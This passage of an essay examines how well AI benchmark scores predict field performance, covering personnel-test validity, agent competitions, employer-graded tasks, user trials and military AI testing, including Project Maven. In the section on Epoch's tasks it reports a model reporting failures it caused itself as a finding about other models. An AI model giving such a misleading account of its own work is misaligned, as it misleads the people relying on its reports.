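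Newer evidence from jobs in general is less encouraging. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2024) covers 153 samples from this century, totaling 40,740 people, and reports an average uncorrected correlation of only .16 between general cognitive ability and overall job performance. The JPM figures may be higher because the hands-on tests did not measure effort.

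### Many decisions and one decision

A correlation of .38 is valuable to an organisation that makes thousands of similar decisions. Suppose test scores and performance are both normally distributed, and an army takes 50 recruits from the top half of applicants by test score and 50 from the bottom half. The first group would have the higher average performance about 99.9 percent of the time.

Even small improvements in validity can save money on this scale. Burgoyne and colleagues cite a calculation that raising the validity of the Navy's test for air traffic controllers by .02 would prevent 15 training failures per 1,000 sailors. At $100,000 per failure, that would save $1.5 million.

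With the same correlation, a test score is a weak guide to any one person's performance. If performance has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, a recruit whose test score is one standard deviation above average has an expected performance of about 54, with a 95 percent range of 36 to 72. Without a test score the range would be 30 to 70, so the test shifts the forecast slightly and hardly narrows it. If the army picks two applicants at random, the one with the higher score will be the better performer only 62 percent of the time, or 58 percent if the correlation is .26.

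Suppose a benchmark predicted a diagnostic adviser's workshop results as well as the AFQT predicts hands-on performance, which nobody has shown. The higher-scoring of two advisers would then be the better one 62 percent of the time. Over 50 separate purchases, an army could expect to choose the better adviser about 31 times, compared with 25 by tossing a coin. But an army buying a diagnostic adviser makes one choice for all its workshops, so it would have a 38 percent chance of having the worse adviser everywhere.

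## How well AI benchmarks have predicted results outside the test

AI researchers have not yet produced a counterpart to the AFQT's correlation of .26 with hands-on performance, because few of them have both benchmark scores and measurements of work for the same large set of models. Studies that use one benchmark to predict another cover dozens of models, but the outcome they predict is still a test score. Studies in which experts grade models' work typically cover about half a dozen, and trials in which people use AI to do a task hardly compare models at all. Studies that more closely resemble the field can therefore show less about whether benchmark scores rank models correctly.

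### From one benchmark to another

A model that scores well on common-sense benchmarks should also do well on other tasks that require common sense. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* tested this on 23 open-weight models. The benchmarks included HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, and WinoGrande, in which it works out what an ambiguous word refers to. The eight other tasks ranged from tracking a character's mistaken beliefs to recognising sarcasm and indirect requests.

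Strong positive correlations were mostly confined to two of the eight tasks, one on mistaken beliefs and one on physical events. A model's rank on a common-sense benchmark differed from its rank on a criterion task by six places on average. With 23 models, two unrelated rankings would differ by an average of 7.7 places, so the benchmarks predicted rank only a little better than chance. On average, about one of the top three models on a benchmark was also in the top three on a task. On a task about what speakers imply, models with higher common-sense scores tended to do worse on one of the two measures.

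Some of this is probably noise, since the smallest task had 31 items, which gives a model's score a standard error of up to nine points. But every test used the same multiple-choice scoring, which should have made the benchmarks look more predictive. The models are also old (one family, OPT, dates from 2022), and newer ones might behave differently.

The researchers also ran filtered or reworded versions of the benchmarks, designed to remove known faults, but none consistently predicted better than the originals. WinoGrande correlated .88 with the task on mistaken beliefs, while its reworded version correlated only .35. Fixing a benchmark's faults may be worthwhile for other reasons, but it isn't evidence that the benchmark predicts better.

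*One Capability or Many?* got much more favourable results with newer models and a broader predictor. Four of the 12 benchmarks on its leaderboard imitate paid work or the use of software tools, including GDPval, a set of professional tasks, and Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. The paper predicted the scores of 96 model configurations on each of these four from the other 11 benchmarks. A simple average of the 11 accounted for 77 percent of the variation among configurations not used to fit the equation, a correlation of about .88. Three separate factors accounted for slightly more, 81 percent, but the simple average predicted better with another type of prediction method.

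The correlation of .88, which would be extraordinary in personnel testing, is so high partly because the 11 predictors of each work-like benchmark always included the other three. Terminal-Bench, for example, helped predict GDPval. The paper didn't include the harder test of withholding all four at once. The models also came out at different times, which inflates correlations, and release date and model size alone accounted for 46 percent of the variation. The leaderboard also contains no outside results.

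The two studies conflict less than they seem to. One tests whether a benchmark with a particular label predicts performance on tasks that should need the same ability, and the other tests whether a broad average predicts scores on more tests of the same general kind. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* helps explain why their results differ. Among its 17 capability benchmarks, those with different labels, such as "reasoning" and "knowledge", often ranked models as similarly as those with the same label. A buyer may therefore learn little from a benchmark's label beyond what the general level of a model's scores already shows.

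Among the paper's 39 safety benchmarks, by contrast, even those with the same label often correlated only weakly, perhaps because their designers meant different things by it. One widely reported measure of social bias correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other measures of bias. A buyer who cares about harmful errors can't assume that a system with a good score on one safety benchmark would do well on another, let alone in the field.

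### A competition with hidden scenarios

The clearest apparent failure of prediction comes from a competition on industrial maintenance, described in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026). Teams built *agents*, systems in which a model plans a task and carries it out with software tools, to diagnose faults and generate work orders for equipment such as chillers. Every team had to use the same model, LLaMA-3-70B. Teams could change only how the agent wrote its plan in the planning track, and only how it carried out the plan in the execution track.

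Of the 149 teams that registered, only about 24 scored above zero. The organisers took each team's best entry on 11 public scenarios and ran it on 11 hidden ones, which involved kinds of equipment that the public scenarios hadn't covered.

| | Planning | Execution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teams | 20 | 13 |
| Average public score | 54.0 | 54.6 |
| Average hidden score | 42.7 | 53.2 |
| Rank correlation, public with hidden | .69 | −.13 |

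In the execution track, the team that led on the public scenarios solved eight of those 11 but only five of the hidden ones. Two teams that had solved five public scenarios solved seven hidden ones. Patel and colleagues conclude that public execution scores "carry no signal about hidden performance".

Thirteen teams are too few to support that claim. *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, a companion paper with the same lead author (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026), gives a 95 percent interval of about −.64 to .45 for the execution result and calls it only suggestive. The scores were also very coarse. One scenario was worth nine points, and the 13 teams had only five different public scores among them.

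A score from 11 scenarios has a standard error of about 15 points. Suppose the teams' true success rates had a standard deviation of 10 points, which is plausible when they all used the same model. The scores' reliability would then be about .31, so public and hidden scores would correlate only about .31 even if every team were exactly as good on the new equipment as on the old. The execution result is therefore much better evidence that 11 scenarios are too few to rank 13 similar agents than that skill failed to carry over, for which it is weak evidence.

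The competition's ranking also depended on how the scores were combined. The organisers intended to give a 10 percent weight to a measure of how well the agents' answers matched in meaning. But they recorded it on a scale of 0 to 1 while the other scores ran from 0 to 100, so it had almost no effect on the total. Fixing the scale would have swapped first and second place. Patel and colleagues tried 80 combinations of weights and scales, and the official winner came first in only 44 percent of them.

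*Beyond Static Leaderboards* proposes ranking agents by "predictive validity" instead of average score. Its formula starts with an agent's average and subtracts penalties if its rank changes between sets of scenarios or its scores vary widely. This would reward consistency, which is worthwhile, but predictive validity is usually a property of a test, not of an individual agent. The new scenarios are also just more benchmark questions, such as questions about hydraulic pumps after questions about chillers. An agent could rank consistently on all of them without being useful to a technician.

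### Rankings carry over better than scores

When agents are tested under new conditions, their scores often change more than their ranking does. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) used a subset of the tasks in eight agent benchmarks to predict the full results, and predicted the ranking better than the scores. In one test on a web-browsing benchmark, the predicted and actual rankings correlated above .90, but the predicted scores were less accurate than always guessing the average.

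This combination is possible because a correlation does not depend on how good the agents are as a group. The paper therefore argues that ranking agents is easier to defend than estimating how capable they are. It also cites a review in which seven of ten widely used agent benchmarks either let trivial agents pass or gave credit for wrong results. Faults like these may raise every agent's score without changing their ranking much.

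The outcome being predicted was still performance on the benchmark itself. Rankings agree less reliably across different benchmarks. A study cited in *Beyond Static Leaderboards* compared six agent benchmarks and found rank correlations from .32 to .85.

### Graded against an employer's standard

Epoch AI, which publishes an index combining many benchmarks into one scale, has also tested models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October 2026 round. Six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, data centre research and experiment planning. Each model had its own workspace, about as much background information as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help.

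In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65 percent of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a staff member had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but limited their output length so tightly that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Meeting a few easy requirements in a task like that would raise the score without making the experiment useful.

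*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) covers six models. Two newer models in the group roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index but were 17 points apart on Epoch's own tasks.

| Model | Round | Epoch's index | Requirements met |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October | 166 | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 169 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 174 | 82% |
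| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | about 174 | 65% |

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) noted in *The Epoch Brief* that the index score for Fable 5.2 was a record. If the tasks and grading were the same in both rounds, Anthropic's model gained eight points on the index and 17 at work, while OpenAI's gained about five on the index and none at work.

How reliable the 17-point gap is depends on how much the two models' results varied from task to task. If there were again 11 tasks, and the difference between the models had a standard deviation of 25 points across them, the 95 percent range for the gap would run from about 0 to 34 points. The gap is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

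A single index can also hide differences in models' strengths, which matter to a buyer whose tasks need only some of those strengths. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee broke an earlier edition of the index down by subject. GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Fable 5.1 overall, with a record score in mathematics, but three points behind it in software engineering.

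A model's ranking also depends on whose tasks are used. In the same month, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, though they found it weak at software engineering. On Epoch's tasks, it had finished well behind Fable 5.2. The two results could both be right because, although both sets of tasks come from real work, making a chart for a research report has little in common with designing a chip.

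In the two rounds at Epoch, the gaps that the index failed to predict were between the top models, whose scores differ least. It may predict better over a wider range of scores. In October, the open-weight models struggled even with clearly defined tasks, and the best of them also scored 11 points below the leaders on the index's cybersecurity version.

Epoch's main result, that no model met its standard for employees, is partly due to how it chose the tasks. It had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If an employer removes each task once a model can do it, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail. Removing tasks this way is sensible for tracking progress, but it makes the results a poor estimate of how much of the job a model could take over.

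The Remote Labor Index judges AI agents by paying clients' standards. Human judges compare an agent's work on a freelance project, such as an architectural drawing or an animation, with the work of the professional who was paid for it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5 percent of projects when the index first appeared. Claude Fable 5 later did so on 15.8 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 on 6.3 percent. The newer agents also had better supporting software, so better models don't account for the whole increase.

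### Code that passes its tests

Software benchmarks allow an unusually direct check, because a program's maintainers can judge whether they would accept a change that passed the automated tests.

The evaluation organisation METR compared SWE-bench Verified results with the judgments of project maintainers in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the benchmark's tests. They also rejected about a third of the original human fixes, which the projects had accepted, so METR adjusted its estimate to account for this. The agents, which dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, were at a disadvantage because they couldn't revise their changes in response to maintainers' comments, as human programmers can.

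A score of 80 percent therefore does not mean that 80 percent of an agent's changes would be good enough to use. The benchmark could still rank agents correctly. For example, if maintainers rejected half of every agent's passing changes, the order would stay the same.

Some newer benchmarks try to include the maintainer's judgement in the score. *FrontierCode 2.0*, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 49.1 percent, in Anthropic's comparison the following month. Such a benchmark covers more of what maintainers want, but its scores still need to be compared with what maintainers do, because the OSS's elaborate exercises also resembled the job and predicted performance in it unevenly.

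### Models alone and people using them

Most AI systems work with a person, whose results may be very different from those of the model alone. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, ran a randomised trial with 1,298 members of the British public. Participants read descriptions of medical problems and had to decide what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek, from self-care to an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

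Working alone, three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right kind of care in 56.3 percent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right care in fewer than 44.2 percent, no better than the control group. Neither the models' scores on medical examination questions nor tests in which another model played the patient predicted these lower results.

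In METR's study *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. They expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, but they took 19 percent longer with it (95 percent confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). Afterwards they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20 percent.

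*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), a follow-up with newer tools, estimated that AI saved programmers time instead of slowing them down. Programmers from the first study took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits 4 percent less, though the ranges for both estimates included no effect. Many programmers were now unwilling to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent said they had kept some tasks out of the study for that reason. If those were the tasks where AI helped most, the study underestimated its benefit. METR concluded that it needed a different design.

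In the third trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 novices attempted a set of laboratory tasks over several weeks, using either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the other group (6.6 percent) completed the core set, so the trial could hardly have detected anything but a huge effect on completion. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. A pooled estimate put its success rate on a typical task at 1.4 times the other group's, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may well have helped a little, and the trial can't rule out a large benefit.

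All these trials used models well behind those of late 2026. Newer models might ask better questions or do more of the work themselves, and METR's follow-up suggests that such results can change quickly. But benchmark scores didn't predict the earlier failures, so nobody can rely on them to predict how much the results will change.

### How a capable model can fail to help

In the medical trial, much of the loss occurred during the conversation. People often left out symptoms that mattered, and when a model suggested several conditions, they didn't always pick the right one. A benchmark question contains all the relevant facts and ends when the model answers, so it tests neither step.

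Losses at each step add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the mechanics' adviser names the right cause in 90 percent of cases when the description is complete and 50 percent when it isn't, and that mechanics give a complete description 70 percent of the time. The adviser will be right in 78 percent of cases. If mechanics act on correct advice only 60 percent of the time, the adviser will lead directly to the right repair in 47 percent of cases. In the remaining cases, the mechanic has already used part of the hour, and finds the fault in time in 30 percent of those cases. Overall, mechanics with the adviser succeed in 63 percent of cases, barely more than the 60 percent they achieve without it.

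Better use of the present model would raise the success rate more than a better model would. If the model were right in every case, even when the description was poor, the success rate would rise to 72 percent. If mechanics instead acted on correct advice 90 percent of the time, the rate would rise to 79 percent with no change in the model or its benchmark score.

The other two trials suggest further reasons. The programmers in METR's trial had to write instructions, wait for the AI and check its output, and they accepted fewer than half of its suggestions. They already knew their projects well, so they had less to gain from advice than a newcomer would. Laboratory work requires manual skill. Written advice can explain a technique, but people still have to practice it.

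People using a model don't always do worse than the model alone. A mechanic can see, hear and smell things that nobody typed into the adviser, and may catch its mistakes. But a score for the model alone isn't enough to predict whether people using it will do better or worse than it does.

### Shortlisting or justifying

*Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI* argues that benchmarks can be used to shortlist systems but not to justify using them. The medical trial is the best support for this view, because the same models did very well alone but gave their users no measurable advantage. METR's first study and the maintainers' reviews are also consistent with this view. The paper also argues that suppliers have little reason to pay for a trial that might go badly as long as a high benchmark score is enough to sell a system, and it calls for policies that reward developers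 for clinical evidence.

The paper's observation that many accurate systems failed, while some with modest scores helped patients, is weaker evidence than it looks because it covers only the cases where the benchmark was wrong. Judging a test also requires knowing how many high scorers succeeded and how many low scorers failed. In the National Research Council's hypothetical table, some low scorers did well and some high scorers failed, but the test was still very useful.

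The best case for relying on general capability scores starts with their speed. They are available within days of a model's release, whereas a trial takes months and may describe a model that nobody still uses. *One Capability or Many?* shows that a simple average of scores predicts a good deal about how models will do on tests they haven't yet taken, and *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* suggests that rankings can remain reliable even when the scores themselves do not. A buyer has to choose some model, and even a modest correlation is better than picking at random. Someone who wants help drafting letters, and can switch to another model next week, has little need for a randomised trial.

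The two positions are closer than they sound, because shortlisting also depends on benchmark scores predicting field performance. If they didn't, a shortlist of high scorers would be no better than one chosen at random. The positions differ on how strong the relationship is and how much a trial would add.

A calculation shows how this might work for the mechanics' army. Suppose that it can choose from 30 unrelated advisers, that scores and workshop performance are normally distributed, and that a trial measures performance without error. The table gives the expected performance of the adviser it chooses, in standard deviations above the average candidate.

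| Method | Correlation 0 | Correlation .40 | Correlation .88 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buy the top scorer | 0 | .8 | 1.8 |
| Try out the top five scorers and buy the best | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Try out all 30 and buy the best | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If the correlation is .88, the figure for predicting one benchmark from others, a trial adds little and the army could reasonably buy the top scorer. If it is .40, trying out five advisers doubles the benefit of using the benchmark alone, and trying out the other 25 would add much less. No study has yet shown which figure is right for current models in real work. Epoch's results suggest that the correlation is well below .88 among the very best models, but they cover too few models to show how far below.

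The table covers only the choice between advisers, where the case for using general capability scores is strongest. On whether the best adviser performs well enough to use, the evidence favours the clinical paper. A human would still have had to redo or correct every task submitted by the two leading models in Epoch's October test.

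## Operational testing of military AI systems

Armed forces usually test equipment in two ways before they rely on it. *Developmental testing* checks whether a system meets its specification, for example whether a radar detects a small aircraft at 20 kilometres. The engineers and officials responsible for the system run most of these tests, under controlled conditions, to find and fix faults. *Operational testing* checks whether the system works for its real users under realistic conditions. A radar that meets every specification could still fail if a tired crew can't read its screen in sunlight. According to *Title 10 US Code*, a summary by the Pentagon's testing office, US law calls for equipment meant for "typical military users" to be field-tested under "realistic combat conditions".

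In validation terms, developmental results are a predictor, and operational results are an intermediate criterion much closer to combat. The M16 rifle shows how badly developmental results can predict performance in the field. An early version did very well in a 1962 trial with South Vietnamese troops, but a few years later the rifle often jammed when American soldiers used it in Vietnam. A House subcommittee that investigated in 1967 put much of the blame on a new propellant powder, which the Army had adopted after the early trials. The powder made the rifle fire faster and left more dirt inside. Soldiers were also short of cleaning equipment. Many rifles fired too fast to pass their acceptance tests with the new powder, so the Army let the manufacturer keep testing with the old one, even though soldiers didn't have ammunition that used it.

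Congress created an independent testing office in 1983. A letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) attributes this to the M16 and to the test failures of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, and gives the Senate vote as 91 to 5. Congress added live-fire testing in 1986 after unrealistic trials of the Bradley armoured vehicle, according to the campaign group POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*.

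The case for independence is that a service that has spent years and billions of dollars on a weapon has a lot to lose from a bad result. The U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* section therefore requires the office's head to be a civilian whom the President chooses without regard to party and the Senate confirms. The President can dismiss the director but must give Congress the reasons. The office supervises the tests independently, but the services still run them.

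### What the US manual asks of AI

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets detailed rules for the operational testing of AI-enabled systems. Testers have to evaluate the complete system, including its hardware, other software and operators, as well as the model inside it. For a drone that uses image recognition to find tanks, for example, they would have to test the drone and its operators as well as the image-recognition model.

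The testers first define the full range of conditions in which the drone will work, such as desert, forest, snow and darkness, and collect evidence across that range. They also look for conditions that could push the drone beyond its limits. They have to test the model as installed, because compressing it to fit the drone's small computer may change what it recognises. They can simulate rare or dangerous conditions, but they have to validate the simulations separately.

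Next come the data, which the manual divides into four sets.

| Dataset | Purpose | Shared with the developer? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Teaches the model | Yes |
| Validation | Checks learning and tunes the model's settings | Yes |
| Test | Measures the finished model | Yes |
| Independent test | Measures operational performance | No |

The independent set can't contain any item from the other three. It should include unfamiliar kinds of example, allow for faulty inputs, and grow over time. These requirements give it better protection against test-item leakage than most public benchmarks have. But a lower score on the withheld images wouldn't prove leakage, because they are also meant to be harder.

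The testers then check whether the operators can predict what the drone will do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and react in time, and whether their instructions are good enough. They also attack the system as an enemy might. An enemy could tamper with the training data (*data poisoning*), disguise tanks so that the model overlooks them (*evasion*), or query the system to learn how it works. Because enemies adapt, a good result against current disguises may not hold for later ones.

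Testing continues after the drone enters service. Its managers must decide in advance which changes will require new tests. Such a rule would have required new tests of the M16 when its powder changed. Testers also have to watch for *drift*, in which images from the field gradually become different from those the model was trained on. They should also support ways to return to an earlier version if a new one goes wrong.

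The manual leaves a large gap by excluding generative AI and reinforcement learning until testing procedures for them mature. It would not cover the mechanics' adviser, for example, if that used a large language model. It also has no step for calculating how well developers' scores predict operational results, although anyone who followed it for 20 image-recognition models would have the data to do so.

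Developmental testers have similar difficulties. The Department of Defense issued their own guide, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook*, in February 2025, but the issuing office's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* describes the necessary methods and tools as "still emerging".

### Fewer testers and faster deployment

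In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the independent testing office, saying that an internal review had found redundant work. The positions listed in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 authorised civilian posts before the order, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. Senator Warren's office, also citing GAO, puts the starting figure at 126, and Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) puts it at 94 employees. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, for several reasons.

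The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes than before, programmes outside their expertise, or both, and that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. That claim about faults is the opinion of people with an interest in their office's size rather than a count of faulty weapons. Their loss of access to test data for about two months, when a support contract stopped, is harder to dismiss. GAO also found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, and former officials told Defense One that the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety.

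Outsiders can now see less of the office's work. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the office had removed all its public reports from its website. The office also owed Congress a report on how the cuts had affected testing, but had not delivered it by May 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

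At the same time, the department wants to deploy AI faster. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes a January 2026 strategy under which the department, now also called the Department of War, aims to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. The strategy lists test and evaluation among the areas where the department aims to remove "blockers". Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Hegseth has set up a team with authority to waive requirements that aren't in statute. The manual is departmental policy, so the team could presumably waive much of it, though not the underlying law.

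The strategy also makes part of the manual harder to apply. Testers are supposed to judge AI systems against the department's principles for "responsible AI", a term that the strategy redefines. Defense One (2026) quotes the strategy as ruling out models with "ideological 'tuning'" and requiring contracts to permit "any lawful use".

Thirty days is very little time for testing, although slow testing does risk approving models that are already obsolete. In 30 days, the army in the mechanics example could run the adviser silently on about 200 jobs instead of the planned 600, which would widen the margin of error from about 3.5 percentage points to 6. It would also have no time left for trials with mechanics. The army would probably notice if the adviser were disastrous, but it could easily miss that the adviser was mediocre.

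Starting tests earlier would save time without cutting any. In December 2025, GAO recommended that the department involve testers in planning from the start, test repeatedly during development and keep asking users for their views. The department fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. Senator Warren's office wrote that the department had carried out none of them by August 2026.

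NATO is also trying to adopt AI quickly. In March 2025 it bought its own version of the US targeting platform Maven Smart System, about six months after setting out what it needed. Its revised AI strategy of July 2024 calls for an alliance-wide arrangement for testing AI, but this is an aim without the legal force of the US requirement for operational tests.

### How accurate Project Maven has been

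The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video that its analysts had no time to watch. The project now includes image-recognition models and the Maven Smart System, a platform built mainly by the software company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that the platform shows data from many sources on one map, including objects the models have labelled. A user can select a target, compare the weapons available and order a strike.

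Published accuracy figures are scarce and come mostly from journalists. The earliest are from a trial in the Middle East in December 2017 that used video from small ScanEagle drones. UAS Vision reported that the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60 percent of the time at first, and about 80 percent after just over a week and several updates. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* also gives the 80 percent figure, which describes a system that its developers had been adjusting to that location.

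The best-known comparison between Maven and human analysts comes from tests with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which Katrina Manson of Bloomberg reported in February 2024. The analysts identified objects correctly 84 percent of the time and Maven about 60 percent. The gap is hard to interpret without knowing how many images each side saw and how long each had to examine them. Manson later told The Wire China that Maven's developers had struggled to measure accuracy, partly because they had no human baseline. The developers also objected that the comparison was unfair, because the software could search far more territory than any person and leave people to check what it found.

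Accuracy fell sharply in unfamiliar places. The Afghanistan figure below comes from *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book on the project, and the Philippines and Ukraine figures come from her interview with The Wire China.

| Conditions | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| Middle East, December 2017, first days | about 60% |
| Same trial, just over a week in | about 80% |
| Afghanistan | 70% |
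| Philippines | 30% or lower |
| Ukraine, 2022, before retraining | 10 to 30% |
| 18th Airborne Corps tests, reported in 2024 | about 60% (analysts 84%) |

These figures aren't strictly comparable, since the objects and cameras varied and "correct" may not always have meant the same thing. But a fall from 70 percent to 30 is too large to dismiss. The models had learned to find objects against dusty ground and then had to find them against green jungle. In Ukraine they failed to recognise objects in snow. Accuracy measured in one region may therefore not hold in another. Developers collected new satellite images and retrained the models, and scores began to recover, but an army may not have time for this at the start of a war.

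A single figure can also mislead because it doesn't separate missed targets from false alarms. The manual uses *recall* for the share of real targets that a model finds and *precision* for the share of its detections that are real. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model finds 60 percent of tanks and mistakes 0.5 percent of other objects for tanks. In an exercise with 100 tanks and 100 other objects, it would find 60 tanks and raise at most one false alarm, so its precision would be about 99 percent. In a region with 100 tanks and 99,900 other objects, it would still find 60 tanks but raise about 500 false alarms, so its precision would fall to 11 percent even though the model had not changed.

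Supporters of Maven mostly point to its speed. CSIS quotes an assessment of the 18th Airborne Corps's 2023 and 2024 exercises, known as Scarlet Dragon, which found that about 20 people using the system matched the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war. That cell had more than 2,000 people. The comparison measures output and doesn't show how often the targets were right. CSIS also asserts that the platform can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but gives no error rates.

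Language models have since further increased the number of targets the system can process in a day, from about 1,000 to 5,000, according to GZERO Media (2026). They help people search information and compare courses of action, but they don't detect objects in images. The 2024 manual doesn't apply to them because they are generative AI.

### The Iran war and the Minab school strike

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and CSIS states that they used Maven to strike them. Manson said in a podcast that the total had reached about 7,800 by late March (Bateman and Manson, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, 2026). US Central Command has confirmed that it uses AI tools, and its commander has said the tools cut some processes from hours or days to seconds.

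It is less clear how much of the pace was due to Maven. CSIS calls the pace a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system existed, but the number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are in range and how many targets planners chose before the war. Manson reports that both Maven and Anthropic's language model Claude were in use, and that Claude sped up decisions but did not find targets in images.

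One strike hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children, according to *Newsweek*'s *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). In the spring, NPR reported that a preliminary military investigation had found that outdated intelligence was the likely cause. AI's role was unconfirmed at that point, and the Pentagon was still investigating whether Maven had played any part. Later press reports, citing US officials, attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outlook India*'s *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

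Outdated intelligence doesn't settle whether the software contributed to the error. If an old record listed the school as a military building, analysts working from paper files could have made the same mistake. But a platform that gathers such records and moves them quickly towards a strike might have passed on the error faster than anyone could check it. The investigators would need to know what the screen showed, whether it gave the age of the information, and how long the operators had to look. A test of image recognition alone wouldn't reveal any of this, because the model could label a building correctly while a database was wrong about who used it.

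### Why combat yields poor performance data

Even a war can be a poor operational test. Thorndike found combat records from the Second World War incomplete and hard to use, and AI adds further problems.

In combat, nobody has a complete list of the objects a system should have flagged. Suppose a system flags 1,000 objects as military vehicles and analysts confirm 900 of them, so its precision appears to be 90 percent. If it missed 100 other vehicles, its recall is also 90 percent, but if it missed 900, its recall is only 50 percent. Combat records would look the same in both cases, because analysts check what the system flagged and seldom what it ignored. The 900 confirmations may also be unreliable if the label on the screen influenced the analysts.

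Assessing the damage from a strike is no easier. In Ukraine, Maven's models couldn't distinguish intact tanks from tanks with their turrets blown off, so they couldn't be used to check whether a strike had worked. If an army uses the same images and models to choose a target and to assess the result, the assessment may also repeat any targeting mistake.

The people who make the assessments usually want them to be favourable. After the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army claimed that its Patriot missiles had succeeded against more than 70 percent of the Iraqi missiles they engaged over Saudi Arabia and 40 percent over Israel. In 1992 GAO found that the strongest evidence of a destroyed warhead existed for only about 9 percent of engagements. The other missiles hadn't necessarily failed, but the Army had little evidence for its figures. Bateman gives a similar warning about counting targets struck,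 and compares it with the body counts of earlier wars. A count of 7,800 measures how much US forces hit, but not how many of the targets were correct or whether hitting them helped.

Secrecy keeps outsiders from checking how well military AI systems perform. *Building the Tech Coalition*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how the Army developed Maven but leaves out details of the system because it is still in use. There is good reason to withhold them, since an enemy who knew that the models failed in snow could exploit the weakness. But Manson notes that the companies supplying the technology don't learn exactly how the military uses it either. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. Without that information, a developer can't compare its benchmark scores with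 results in the field.

Finally, results in combat depend on the operator as well as the system. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a system proposes the wrong target in 10 percent of cases. If operators have time to catch 80 percent of the mistakes, 2 percent of all proposals will lead to strikes on the wrong target. If they are rushed and catch only 30 percent, 7 percent will. The model is the same in both cases, so knowing that a human makes the final decision does little to predict how often strikes will be wrong unless someone has measured how many mistakes the humans catch.

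In an exercise, testers can put real and dummy vehicles in known positions, add some out-of-date records to the database, and give different teams different amounts of time to decide. Because they would know the correct answers, as they would not in a war, they could count every target that the system missed, every false one that it proposed, and every mistake that the operators let through. The exercise would still lack a real enemy and real fear.

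## Setting a standard and deciding on deployment

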